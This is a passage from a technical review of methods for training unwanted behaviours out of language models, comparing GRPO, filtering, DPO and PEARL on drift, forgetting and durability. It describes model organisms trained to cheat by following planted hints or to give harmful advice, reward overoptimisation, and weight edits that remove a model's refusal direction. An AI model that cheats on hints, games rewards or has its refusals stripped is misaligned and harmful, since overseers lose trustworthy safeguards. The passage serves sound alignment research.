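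Light-tailed errors guarantee good results only if they are independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think they often are not. They suspect that dependent errors explain why optimising a learned reward too hard lowers true quality in practice. The classifier that penalises a dialect has a bounded score, so Catastrophic Goodhart cannot occur, but its errors depend on the content of the reply. This dependence is the more likely danger when removing toxicity, and neither clipping the reward nor adding a KL penalty corrects it.

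### Are supervised methods more stable?

Lu and colleagues say that Quark removes behaviours "more stably than alternative methods", but they don't report variation between seeds. The strongest evidence that such methods are more stable in general is that PPO often diverged in Mukobi and colleagues' tuning sweep with LLaMA-7B. PPO was about as stable as SuperHF once both had good settings, so SuperHF's advantage was mainly that its good settings were easier to find.

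By 2026 the gap looks smaller, at least on reasoning tasks. All nine of Chaudhry's main GRPO runs improved on the base model, with largely borrowed settings. The standard deviation over three seeds was 3.9 points on easy problems, 0.5 on mixed ones and 1.7 on the curated set. Individual runs on the easy problems scored between 70.0 and 77.7 per cent. For filtering, the standard deviation was between 1.0 and 1.1 points, but this excludes variation from sampling because all three seeds shared one set of sampled replies.

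Supervised training is also sensitive to implementation details. Chaudhry's first filtering recipe didn't train the token that ends a reply, and the share of validation replies that hit the length limit rose to 36 per cent. The whole tuning sweep had to start again. Measured accuracy also varied between machines, so detecting small differences between methods requires several seeds and the same hardware.

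Policy-gradient methods still have more ways to fail than filtering. GRPO removed the value network, but software mismatch became a serious problem on long runs, even for plain REINFORCE. Filtering is therefore the safer choice for a short first attempt, though a tested GRPO set-up is probably stable enough for most behaviour removal. There is little direct evidence for this, because the studies that measured variation between seeds did not train models to remove a specific behaviour.

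### Warning signs and first responses

| Sign | Likely cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance near or below zero | poor value network | train it alone first, or switch to GRPO or RLOO |
| KL climbs while reward stays flat | steps too large or a faulty KL term | restore a checkpoint, lower the learning rate, check the estimator |
| Replies share the same openings and entropy falls | collapse | threshold the reward, raise β or run fewer filtering rounds |
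| Reward falls after hundreds of steps while KL looks normal | software mismatch | compare both programs' token probabilities, then cap the weights |
| Training loss falls far more than filtering can explain | memorisation | make fewer passes or add prompts |
| Average improves but provocative prompts do not | easy prompts dominate | limit the kept replies per prompt |
| Best and worst labels give similar scores | model ignores the labels | balance the labels and train longer |
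| Quantile boundaries almost coincide | labels no longer mark the behaviour | stop, or use a fixed threshold |
| Score improves while some topics or dialects disappear | scorer exploitation | read the rejected replies, then change the threshold or scorer |

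## How far each method moves the model from its base

A fair comparison of drift holds the amount of behaviour removed constant. In the running example, suppose one method leaves 10 per cent unwanted replies at a reverse KL of 0.30 nats, and another leaves 2 per cent at 0.35 nats. The second model is further from the base model, but removing more of the behaviour also requires a higher minimum KL. That minimum is 0.037 nats for the first model and 0.153 for the second, so the excess drift is 0.263 nats for the first and 0.197 for the second. If two models have the same final rate of unwanted replies on a prompt, the minimum is the same for both, and any difference between their KLs is a difference in excess drift.

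It is better to train each method with many settings than to compare single runs, because a higher learning rate alone can increase both removal and drift. Plotting the unwanted rate against the drift then gives each method's Pareto frontier, the line through the runs that no other run of the same method beats on both measures. Both methods need a thorough search, since a method with more runs has more chances of a lucky result. Most published frontiers plot accuracy on a newly learned task instead of removal, and accuracy lost on old tasks instead of KL.

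### RL's Razor

Shenfeld and colleagues trained the open model Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They trained one set of models with GRPO, using a yes-or-no reward and no KL term, and another with supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts. The correct answers for fine-tuning came from DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. They measured forgetting as the drop in scores on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and programming.

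GRPO improved on each new task with almost no loss on the old benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new tasks but lost old abilities, most sharply in mathematics, where even a small gain on the new task came with a large drop on the old benchmarks. The hyperparameter search did not favour GRPO, since the listed settings allow 80 combinations for supervised fine-tuning and only 10 for GRPO, with overlapping learning rates.

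To find out what determines forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues used a toy problem with a network small enough to train hundreds of times. The network first learned to classify pictures of clothing and to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many different output distributions achieved full accuracy. They then trained the network further on the digits alone and measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing. The table shows how well a quadratic function of each measure fits the forgetting data (R², where 1 is a perfect fit).

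| Measure of change | R² in the toy problem |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between outputs | 0.80 |
| Weight change, best of three measures | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations, better of two measures | 0.55 |

Reinforcement learning and supervised training fell on the same curve, so the same KL meant the same amount of forgetting under either method. For the language models, forward KL predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.71. This is useful because measuring KL requires only prompts from the new task, whereas nobody can list all the old tasks a language model might forget. However, forward and reverse KL scored almost equally in the toy experiments, which gives little reason to prefer forward KL.

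Shenfeld and colleagues ran another toy experiment to separate the effect of the loss function from that of the data. For each image, they calculated the fully correct distribution of labels closest to the original network's output, which is the equivalent of p* for labels instead of replies. They then trained a network on labels drawn from this distribution, using the ordinary supervised loss. It forgot less than any other network, including those trained with reinforcement learning. A supervised loss therefore need not cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning if its target is close to the base model.

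The name "RL's Razor" refers to their explanation of GRPO's advantage. Among the many ways to solve a new task, training on the model's own samples tends towards one with a low KL from the starting point. They tested this on the chemistry task with four methods:

| | Learns from successes and failures | Learns from successes only |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from the current model | GRPO | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 |
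| Fixed answers from other models | SimPO | supervised fine-tuning |

REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0, which is likelihood training on the correct answers among the model's fresh samples, behaved like GRPO, with a small KL from the base model for the accuracy it gained. SimPO, a relative of DPO that compares a good and a bad answer without a reference model, behaved like supervised fine-tuning. Training on incorrect answers as well as correct ones made little difference to forgetting. But the two offline methods, SimPO and supervised fine-tuning, used fixed answers written by other models, so we cannot tell from this test whether fixed answers from the base model itself would have caused as much forgetting.

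### What the theorem covers

Shenfeld and colleagues support the explanation with a lemma and a theorem. The lemma is the result from the first section of this comparison: filtering a model's samples gives the fully acceptable distribution with the lowest reverse KL from that model. The theorem treats training as a repeated pair of steps,

q_t = the distribution in P* with the lowest KL(q‖π_t),

π_{t+1} = the model in Π with the lowest KL(q_t‖π),

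where P* contains every distribution with only acceptable replies, and Π contains every distribution the network can represent. The first step filters the current model's output. The second fits the model to the filtered output by maximum likelihood. Under certain conditions, the sequence converges to the model in both P* and Π with the lowest reverse KL from the original.

The proof assumes a finite set of replies, a yes-or-no reward and a family Π with a special geometric structure (an exponential family). Neural networks generally lack this structure, as Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge. The proof also assumes that each fit is exact or that the errors have a finite sum. Two other assumptions conflict if taken literally: every model in Π must give every reply a positive probability, but some model in Π must give unwanted replies zero probability. The result is therefore best read as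 describing a limit that training can approach.

If the model can represent any distribution, the first filtering step reaches p*. In that case, the theorem explains why a model's own samples are a better source of training data than outside demonstrations, but gives no reason to keep resampling.

A real policy-gradient update also takes only one small step rather than fitting its target completely. Suppose the base model gives two acceptable replies probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 and an unwanted one 0.2, using a softmax over a separate adjustable score for each reply. Following the exact gradient of expected reward until the unwanted reply is down to 0.02 changes the ratio of the acceptable ones from 3:1 to about 7.7:1, because the more common reply gets larger updates. The reverse KL from the base model is then 0.21 nats, while the lowest possible with the unwanted reply at 0.02 is 0.153.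 Policy gradients therefore tend towards a solution near the base model, but not necessarily the nearest one.

### Does KL predict forgetting elsewhere?

*Retaining by Doing* repeated the comparison with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The target tasks were following precise instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and the Countdown number puzzle. After training on one task, each model was tested on the other two, on mathematics and on two safety datasets. The paper compared GRPO with two supervised methods. One trained on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and the other, Self-SFT, trained on the base model's own correct answers, sampled once.

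The next table gives the average drop on the other tasks, in percentage points, followed by the forward KL from the base model.

| Base model and target task | Self-SFT | Outside answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 6.9 (KL 52.4) | 26.2 (KL 61.1) | 1.6 (KL 2.6) |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 34.6 (KL 39.3) | 28.9 (KL 48.4) | 0.3 (KL 4.1) |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 25.3 (KL 796.7) | 24.2 (KL 1,254.7) | −0.6 (KL 70.6) |
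| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 3.0 (KL 25.0) | 6.2 (KL 47.8) | 0.6 (KL 1.5) |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 14.0 (KL 3.0) | 11.9 (KL 9.2) | 0.5 (KL 0.4) |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 (KL 896.1) | 29.5 (KL 846.6) | 0.9 (KL 34.9) |

The correlation of 0.52 mentioned earlier corresponds to an R² of only 0.27, but it pools three tasks with very different KL scales. The Qwen model moved 34.9 nats and lost 0.9 points with GRPO on Countdown, but moved 3.0 nats and lost 14.0 points with Self-SFT on MMLU. Within each task, the correlation calculated from the same table is 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for both Countdown and MMLU, so the results agree with Shenfeld and colleagues much better than the pooled figure suggests.

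Even within a task, most of the correlation between KL and forgetting comes from the gap between GRPO and the two supervised methods. Without GRPO, the correlation on Countdown falls to −0.18, though only four models remain. KL can distinguish a large drift from a small one on the same prompts, but it poorly predicts which of two heavily changed models has forgotten more.

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) present a stronger challenge in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*. They taught models new information from synthetic news in one experiment and biomedical texts in the other. They correlated per-token KL on the training text with the loss of instruction-following and mathematical ability. For the news, all four correlations were positive, from 0.22 to 0.54. For the biomedical texts, three were negative, between −0.40 and −0.55,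 and the fourth was 0.39.

Each correlation rests on only six data points, as Padmanabhan and colleagues acknowledge. With so few points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in absolute value to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and none of these does. The comparison also includes no reinforcement learning, so it lacks the contrast that produced most of the signal in the other two studies. The results are fair evidence that KL is not a reliable way to rank variants of supervised training, but weak evidence against the broader pattern.

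### When a model's own samples are out of date

Self-SFT is the one-round filtering described earlier. Its heavy forgetting is surprising because its training file holds samples from p*, the ideal target in the toy problem. The forgetting must therefore come from how training approaches the target. The file held at most five replies per prompt, and the model went through it twice, so it could learn those particular replies along with the general behaviour. The learning rate may also have been too high. In *Retaining by Doing*, a learning rate ten times lower reduced forgetting, but the model then fell short of the target accuracy even after more passes.

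Resampling largely solved the problem. Iterative-SFT generated and filtered new replies at the start of each epoch, as RAFT does. For the two Qwen models on IFEval and MMLU, it matched or exceeded the accuracy of training on outside answers, with mild forgetting or none. Supervised training on replies saved from a GRPO run also caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself. *Retaining by Doing* concludes that approximately on-policy data can be enough to limit forgetting. Sampling once per epoch is simpler and takes less compute than sampling at every step.

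The paper also tests GRPO with other parts removed. Without the KL penalty, the balance of gains and losses was similar in every case except the Llama models trained on IFEval. Plain REINFORCE, which does not compare replies within a group, caused almost as little forgetting as GRPO. On MMLU, it raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score by 8.6 points with no loss elsewhere, while training on outside answers raised it by 11.1 points but lost 38.5 elsewhere. The low forgetting on Countdown is less informative, because a model that learns less can be expected to forget less, and REINFORCE improved the same model by only 7.5 points there, compared with 60.4 for GRPO.

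*Retaining by Doing* illustrates these results with a simulation using bell curves. The target distribution has one peak for old knowledge and one for the new task. If the model has a single peak, it forgets slightly more under reinforcement learning, which minimises reverse KL, than under supervised training, which minimises forward KL. If the model has two peaks, minimising reverse KL can move one to the new task and leave the old one nearly intact, while minimising forward KL takes probability from the old peak. When the new task is much further away, minimising reverse KL also starts to cause forgetting. Language models presumably resemble the two-peaked case, but the simulation doesn't establish this.

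One round of filtering is still the simplest method to try first when removing a behaviour. Given these results, though, the learning rate should be low, and unrelated abilities need checking even if the unwanted replies have gone. If the model has drifted far from its base, training on fresh samples is a better remedy than making more passes over the old ones.

### A different explanation

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, found the same gap in a harder setting. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that reads both images and text on seven tasks in sequence. After supervised training on all seven, accuracy on the science-question task fell from 95.2 to 76.1 per cent, and the score on a general test of college-level questions fell from 52.1 to 40.1. With reinforcement learning, the score on the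 general test rose to 54.2.

In the June 2026 version of the paper, Lai and colleagues attribute this stability to selective updates. If the model fails every attempt at a question, a method such as GRPO receives no useful signal and leaves the model unchanged, whereas supervised training still updates it towards the answer. They also found that neither the KL penalty nor written-out reasoning was the main cause of the stability.

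The two rival papers describe Lai and colleagues' explanation differently. Shenfeld and colleagues take it to be learning from negative examples, and respond with the four-way test, in which negative examples made little difference. *Retaining by Doing* takes it to be a particular way of estimating advantages, and responds with plain REINFORCE. Neither experiment directly tests selective updates, because REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 also ignores questions that the model never answers correctly.

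Self-SFT is a better test because it also drops every question without a correct sample, yet the model trained with it still forgot heavily. Selective updates may contribute, but they don't seem to be enough without fresh data. The gap in forgetting could also come from the settings Lai and colleagues used, which gave supervised training much smaller batches and a learning rate ten times that of reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues still found a gap with overlapping learning rates, so these settings probably don't fully explain it either.

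### Which abilities change

An average over benchmarks can hide which abilities a model loses. Padmanabhan and colleagues found the largest losses in instruction following, mathematics and programming. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned the synthetic news through ordinary fine-tuning, its instruction-following score fell from 80.7 to 65.8 and its mathematics score from 49.9 to 24.5. Its score on a test of varied reasoning tasks fell only from 53.7 to 52.3.

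The vulnerable abilities were those that the model's developers had added or greatly improved after pretraining. Across tasks, the gain from this post-training correlated with the later loss of ability at 0.83 to 0.98 in three models and 0.56 in a fourth. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning partly returns a model to its pretrained behaviour. If so, training a chat model against one fault could weaken its other learned behaviours, such as refusing dangerous requests, while leaving its general knowledge intact, so a benchmark of factual knowledge would not detect the change.

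In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) tracked a model's abilities through two stages of reasoning training. They first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on worked solutions, then trained it on mathematics problems using the DAPO recipe. The table compares an early checkpoint, chosen for its good scores outside mathematics, with the model after each stage.

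| Benchmark | Early supervised checkpoint | End of supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 61.4 | 52.1 | 52.3 |
| Truthfulness | 67.0 | 59.5 | 65.2 |
| Safety | 74.5 | 70.1 | 72.9 |
| Professional knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 67.1 | 65.7 | 71.4 |
| Average of six benchmarks | 55.3 | 51.1 | 54.6 |

Reinforcement learning recovered most of the average performance loss but almost none of the lost instruction-following ability. For a smaller Qwen model, it recovered only about a third of the average performance loss. Jin and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning mainly restores abilities lost later in supervised training, and usually does not beat the best earlier checkpoint. In their main experiment, recovery worked only from a middle range of checkpoints, where the model already solved roughly 40 to 80 per cent of the training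 problems. Test loss on the training task kept falling while the other abilities declined, so monitoring it would not have shown when to stop.

Training can harm a model's chat ability far more than these scores suggest. In *Retaining by Doing*, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model won 41.6 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat, before this training. It won none after supervised training on the Countdown puzzle, and 42.0 per cent after GRPO on the same puzzle.

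### The price of reward in KL

The results so far favour reinforcement learning, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that PPO used much more KL than best-of-n sampling for the same gain. They studied how far a learned reward can be optimised before true quality declines. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its choices between pairs of replies. They then optimised the proxy with PPO or best-of-n and scored the results with the gold model.

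With d for the square root of the reverse KL from the initial model, these curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: R = d · (α − β · d)

PPO: R = d · (α − β · ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy, and this β is not the KL coefficient of earlier sections. The gold score first rises, then falls as training exploits the proxy's errors. Setting the slope to zero gives a best-of-n peak at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain is lost at twice that distance, or four times the KL. The PPO curve peaks at ln d = α/β − 1 and loses its gain at e times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL.

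Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed its prediction at n = 60,000, where the KL divergence from the base model is about 10 nats. The PPO curve cannot be right very close to the base model, because its slope there is infinite. Larger proxy reward models allowed higher gold scores. The amount of preference data had a less regular effect, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues gave no explicit law for it.

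PPO used more KL than best-of-n, both to improve and to over-optimise. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, and PPO reached the higher peak. They therefore warn against using KL to compare how strongly different methods have optimised a reward. A model can drift in ways that do not affect the reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. The warning does not rule out using KL to compare how far methods move the model from its base when they remove the same amount of unwanted behaviour.

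Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL but did not measurably improve the gold score, which depended only on how far the policy had moved. In effect, it acted like early stopping, though they caution that this result may be sensitive to the settings. The result is consistent with *Retaining by Doing*, where the penalty was seldom the reason for low forgetting, and with the work of Shenfeld and colleagues, who used no penalty. A penalty is still useful for setting the stopping point and stabilising long runs, but it should not be expected to reduce how far a method moves the model for a given improvement.

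Gao and colleagues' results do not conflict with RL's Razor, because the two studies compared reinforcement learning with different baselines. Gao and colleagues compared PPO with selection from the initial model's own samples, which stays close to that model by construction. RL's Razor compared GRPO with training on demonstrations from other models, which can be any distance from the initial model. Reinforcement learning can therefore move a model further than selection does, but less far than training on such demonstrations. The rewards also differ, since Gao and colleagues used a graded score, which keeps rewarding drift after a yes-or-no reward would have stopped.

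Best-of-n in that study also involved no training, and a model fine-tuned on selected replies can end up much further from the base model, as Self-SFT did. The low drift of best-of-n is therefore a reason to choose it as a target, but it does not guarantee that RAFT or other methods that train on selected samples will stay close to the base.

### Fixed preference pairs

The DPO loss depends only on the two replies in each pair, not on where any probability they lose goes. The model can therefore drift very far from its base. Suppose the base model gives a preferred reply a probability of 0.1, a rejected one 0.2, and all other replies 0.7 in total. If training lowers the preferred reply to 0.05 and the rejected one to 0.01, the other replies now total 0.94, and the reverse KL depends on how the model distributes that probability among them.

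| Where the extra 0.24 of probability goes | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|
| Over the other replies in proportion | 0.21 |
| To one reply with base probability 10⁻⁶ | 2.9 |
| To one reply with base probability 10⁻¹² | 6.2 |

As the base probability of the favoured reply approaches zero, the KL grows without limit but the loss stays the same. PPO with a KL penalty would sample that reply about a quarter of the time and subtract a large penalty from its reward. Song, Swamy and colleagues made this argument in *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) and proved that offline methods such as DPO need preference data covering every kind of reply the model might give, while data covering replies near the base model is enough for online methods. They proposed keeping the fixed pairs but estimating a KL penalty on fresh samples.

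The argument shows what the loss permits, not what training usually does. Training starts from the base model, and the network generalises from one reply to similar ones, so nothing in particular pushes it towards a reply with a probability of 10⁻¹².

Experiments show a similar but less dramatic result. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Performance Gap between Online and Offline Alignment Algorithms*, compared online and offline training at equal KL and found a clear advantage for online training. Differences in data coverage or quality did not convincingly explain the gap, and using larger models did not close it. Models trained offline were better than those trained online at telling good replies from bad, but worse at writing good ones.

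*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that DPO and its relatives can also over-optimise, although they train no separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score, the formula that Gao and colleagues used for PPO fitted the results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic curve in d, the form they used for best-of-n, did about as well, so the fit does not show that DPO behaves more like PPO than like best-of-n. Correcting for reply length changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not prevent over-optimisation.

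### The source of the samples

In these studies, drift depended more on where the training samples came from than on whether the loss counts as reinforcement learning. Likelihood training on freshly filtered samples kept the model close to its base, while SimPO, which learns from failures as policy gradients do, did not. Training on samples causes little drift when the current model would often produce them for the same prompt.

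The last condition is important. Padmanabhan and colleagues had the original model rewrite the training documents. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's instruction-following score still fell to 63.9 after it trained on the rewritten news, slightly lower than after training on the original text. Although the model chose the wording, it was unlikely to produce the new facts without the document in its context. The same problem could arise if a model writes safe-sounding replies under a special instruction and is then trained on them without that instruction.

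On this basis, PPO, GRPO and RAFT with frequent resampling should drift least for a given change, while ordinary DPO and training on human-written replies should drift most. One-round filtering falls in between, and its drift depends heavily on the learning rate. Quark is harder to place because it keeps sampling new replies but also trains on old ones, a combination Shenfeld and colleagues did not study. Its preference for the top quantile also adds drift.

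Almost none of this evidence comes from removing a behaviour. The models were learning mathematics, puzzles or new facts, and safety was tested only as an existing ability that training might damage. Lu and colleagues compared PPO with Quark on toxicity, but they reported perplexity under another model rather than KL. Khalifa and colleagues measured KL, but mostly for features that GPT-2 rarely produced.

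The methods may differ less in how far they move the model when the goal is to remove a behaviour. If four in five replies are already acceptable, full removal requires a KL divergence of only 0.223 nats from the base model, and the model has less to learn from outside demonstrations. Those demonstrations can still bring in another writer's style and opinions, and an easier task does not by itself reduce this drift.

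A rise in forward KL also does not necessarily indicate forgetting here, because forward KL keeps rising as the last unwanted replies disappear, even if nothing else about the model changes. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would train models with GRPO, one-round filtering, refreshed filtering and Quark to the same rate of unwanted replies, then compare both directions of KL separately on provocative and ordinary prompts.

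## Testing whether the behaviour is gone and stays gone

A model can score well on the measure used in training and still be a failure, as gradient-ascent unlearning shows. This method lowers the log-probability of a set of bad examples while training normally on good ones. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He and colleagues used it on their Qwen model that cheats by following planted hints. The cheating rate fell from 71.9 to 0.6 per cent, the lowest of any method they tried, but the model got only 0.7 per cent of the hinted questions right. A log-probability has no lower limit, so the loss on the bad examples gives no stopping point, and training ruined the model's answers while reducing the cheating.

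### Five tests

A second scorer is the easiest check, because it can rate replies that are already stored, and it should rate the original model's replies too. He and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to remove a different, broader misbehaviour from a model. Their usual judge, GPT-4o-mini, then rated 3.8 per cent of the model's replies as misaligned, compared with 8.3 per cent for a Qwen judge with 235 billion parameters and 12.1 per cent for a Nemotron judge. However, the Nemotron judge also flagged 13.0 per cent of replies from the original model, which nobody had trained to misbehave. The rates were therefore comparable only when they came from the same judge, although all the judges ranked the main removal methods in the same order.

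The next test uses prompts from sources not used in training, as Lu and colleagues did with WritingPrompts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) applied this test to ten behaviours in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents, powered by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, devise training methods against sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. For each behaviour, the agents used three to five public benchmarks to guide their work, and their methods were tested on another benchmark that they never saw.

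Chen and colleagues measured the percentage by which training closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score on each benchmark, then combined the percentages using a geometric mean. A method that closes 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third therefore scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53 per cent. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

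Most of the successful methods were familiar. Against sycophancy, 98 per cent of the agents' proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Against power seeking, 95 per cent used preference optimisation, mostly DPO. For jailbreaks, the agents combined safety fine-tuning with an edit to the internal direction that controls refusal. The rules forbade copying a stronger model, and 74 per cent of all methods used text the target model had written itself.

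Prompts that contain the behaviour's trigger need to be tested separately, because they may be rare in ordinary use. If the trigger is unknown, testers can start with whatever accompanied the bad examples in training, such as system prompts, labels and formatting, and with paraphrases of these. For a conditionally trained model, this includes the low-reward tokens. Testers can also begin the model's reply with the first few words of a bad one and see whether the model recovers. They can then use automated auditing tools to look for triggers they haven't thought of. Chen and colleagues used Petri, which simulates multi-turn adversarial conversations, and found less of the unwanted behaviour after training than before for almost every type of failure and conversation length.

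Tests of unrelated abilities measure side effects. Chen and colleagues tested general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) and instruction following (IFEval). They rejected a method if the trained model's 95 per cent confidence interval on any of the three lay entirely below the untrained model's interval. This rule can miss sizeable losses. With 500 questions and a starting accuracy of 70 per cent, each interval would extend about 4 points either way, so a model could lose 8 points and still pass. Setting a maximum acceptable loss in advance would be stricter.

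For larger models, they also rejected methods that made the model refuse more harmless requests or made it more aware of being tested, since a model that behaves well only when tested would pass every other check. The suite still covers only what its designers thought to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated alignment research can look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Chen and colleagues limit their claims to failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure.

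The last test is to fine-tune the model further on harmless data, since released models often get more training. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, show why such a test is needed. They treated refusal, which is usually desirable, as the behaviour to remove. Editing the weights of five models to remove the internal direction associated with refusing requests cut the average refusal rate on harmful prompts from 90 to 6 per cent.

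Supervised fine-tuning on OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset, brought the refusal rate back up to 61 per cent, although only about 0.1 per cent of the dataset's examples were refusals. Reinforcement learning on another dataset left the rate at 7 per cent, but Glass and colleagues caution that the two runs differ in too many ways to compare the algorithms. Fine-tuning reversed only 0.4 per cent of the weight edit on average, so checking that an edit is still in place cannot replace testing the model's behaviour. Evaluators should also search supposedly harmless data for traces of the unwanted behaviour before the test.

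### Two models built to misbehave

He and colleagues tested durability on models they had deliberately trained to misbehave, often called model organisms. These models serve as the base model here, and "original model" means the model before that training.

The narrow version cheats only when given a cue. He and colleagues trained it on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 80 per cent of which carried a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a fake expert opinion or a line of grading code. To remove the cheating, they used 1,000 other hinted questions with correct reasoning and answers. They measured cheating on the questions the model answered correctly without a hint. The cheating rate is the share of these on which it switched to the hinted answer when the hint was added.

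Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code made the broad version give harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as suggesting expired medicine to someone who was bored. This version has no cue, so removal had to rely on 500 general safety prompts with good answers from Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers built the narrow version from both Qwen3-4B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, but used only GPT-OSS-20B for the main broad experiments because the effect was too weak in Qwen3-4B.

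Their own method, PEARL, is the version of GRPO with stored openings mentioned earlier. It works as follows.

1. The misbehaving model writes 50 replies to each training prompt, and a judge keeps the bad ones.
2. In each training step, the program takes the plain prompt and adds two copies of it, each followed by the opening of a stored bad reply, cut at a random point.
3. The current policy writes four or eight continuations from each of these three starting points.
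4. The scorer rates only the new text, and GRPO computes advantages separately for each starting point.

The stored openings matter because ordinary GRPO gives a policy that rarely starts a bad reply almost no training in abandoning one. If later fine-tuning made bad openings likely again, the policy would be unlikely to abandon them. Prefix-SFT, a comparison method, uses the same stored openings but trains the model to imitate a fixed correction followed by a good answer.

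The table gives accuracy with and without the hint, followed by the cheating rate, for the narrow version.

| Method | GPT-OSS: no hint | With hint | Cheating | Qwen: no hint | With hint | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.5% | 43.0% | 26.1% | 53.8% | 42.9% | 19.8% |
| Model trained to cheat | 45.5% | 14.0% | 70.3% | 46.8% | 9.7% | 71.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.2% | 51.1% | 5.9% | 47.4% | 45.6% | 3.9% |
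| Gradient ascent | 56.8% | 31.8% | 44.7% | 39.5% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Prefix-SFT | 56.8% | 48.5% | 8.4% | 47.0% | 44.8% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 56.1% | 50.8% | 6.6% | 25.1% | 1.3% | 74.8% |
| GRPO after brief supervised training | 56.0% | 48.6% | 7.2% | 40.8% | 41.6% | 1.3% |
| PEARL | 58.7% | 55.4% | 2.0% | 49.7% | 48.1% | 1.6% |

PEARL has the best combination of low cheating and high accuracy on both models, but the differences are based on few questions. The test had 200 questions, and the cheating rate is calculated only on those the model answered correctly without a hint. On GPT-OSS-20B, PEARL's cheating rate of 2.0 per cent therefore amounts to about two questions, and supervised fine-tuning's 5.9 per cent to about seven, averaged over three seeds. GRPO's collapse on Qwen is much too large to be noise. Brief supervised training beforehand prevented it because it gave GRPO some acceptable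 replies to reward.

He and colleagues then trained the GPT-OSS-20B models further, either on 6,000 harmless mathematics and programming examples or on the original cheating data. The figures are cheating rates.

| Method | After removal | After 6,000 harmless examples | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 11.1% | 7.5% | 35.5% |
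| Prefix-SFT | 8.4% | – | 9.5% | 35.4% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 5.8% | 21.8% |

PEARL kept the lowest rate throughout, but largely because it started lower. Harmless training roughly doubled the rate for all three methods tested. After 2,000 cheating examples, PEARL's rate was 11 times its starting value, compared with 6 times for supervised fine-tuning. On Qwen, harmless training cut GRPO's rate from 74.8 to 5.2 per cent, repairing most of the damage from its collapse. The rates after the same training were 4.5 per cent for supervised fine-tuning and 4.0 for PEARL. Supervised fine-tuning was the most durable method on Qwen after 2,000 cheating examples.

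PEARL did much better on the broad version. The next table gives the share of misaligned replies before and after renewed training on insecure code. Both GRPO and PEARL had brief supervised training first.

| Method | After removal | After 2,000 examples | After 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | 1.5% | 13.3% | 26.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.8% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
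| Prefix-SFT | 1.6% | 5.1% | 12.5% |
| Gradient ascent on insecure code | 4.3% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| Gradient ascent on harmful replies | 32.1% | 12.7% | 23.1% |
| GRPO | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

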